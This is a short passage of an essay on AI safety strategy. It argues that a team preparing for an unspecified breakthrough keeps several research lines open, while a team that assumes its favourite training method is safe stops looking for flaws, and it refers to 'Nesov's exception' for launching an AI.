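A team that prepares for an unknown miracle has a reason to keep several lines of research open and to be honest about which ones are failing. If governments unexpectedly agreed to halt the race, or someone found a way to read a network's goals, the team would be ready to use the time or the discovery. It would lose that reason if it picked a particular miracle and acted as if it had already happened. For example, if it assumed its favourite training method would turn out to be safe, it would have a reason to go ahead with the method and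 stop looking for flaws. But even a team that prepares for an unknown miracle could not yet use Nesov's exception to launch an AI, because it would still lack a plan with a known chance of working.
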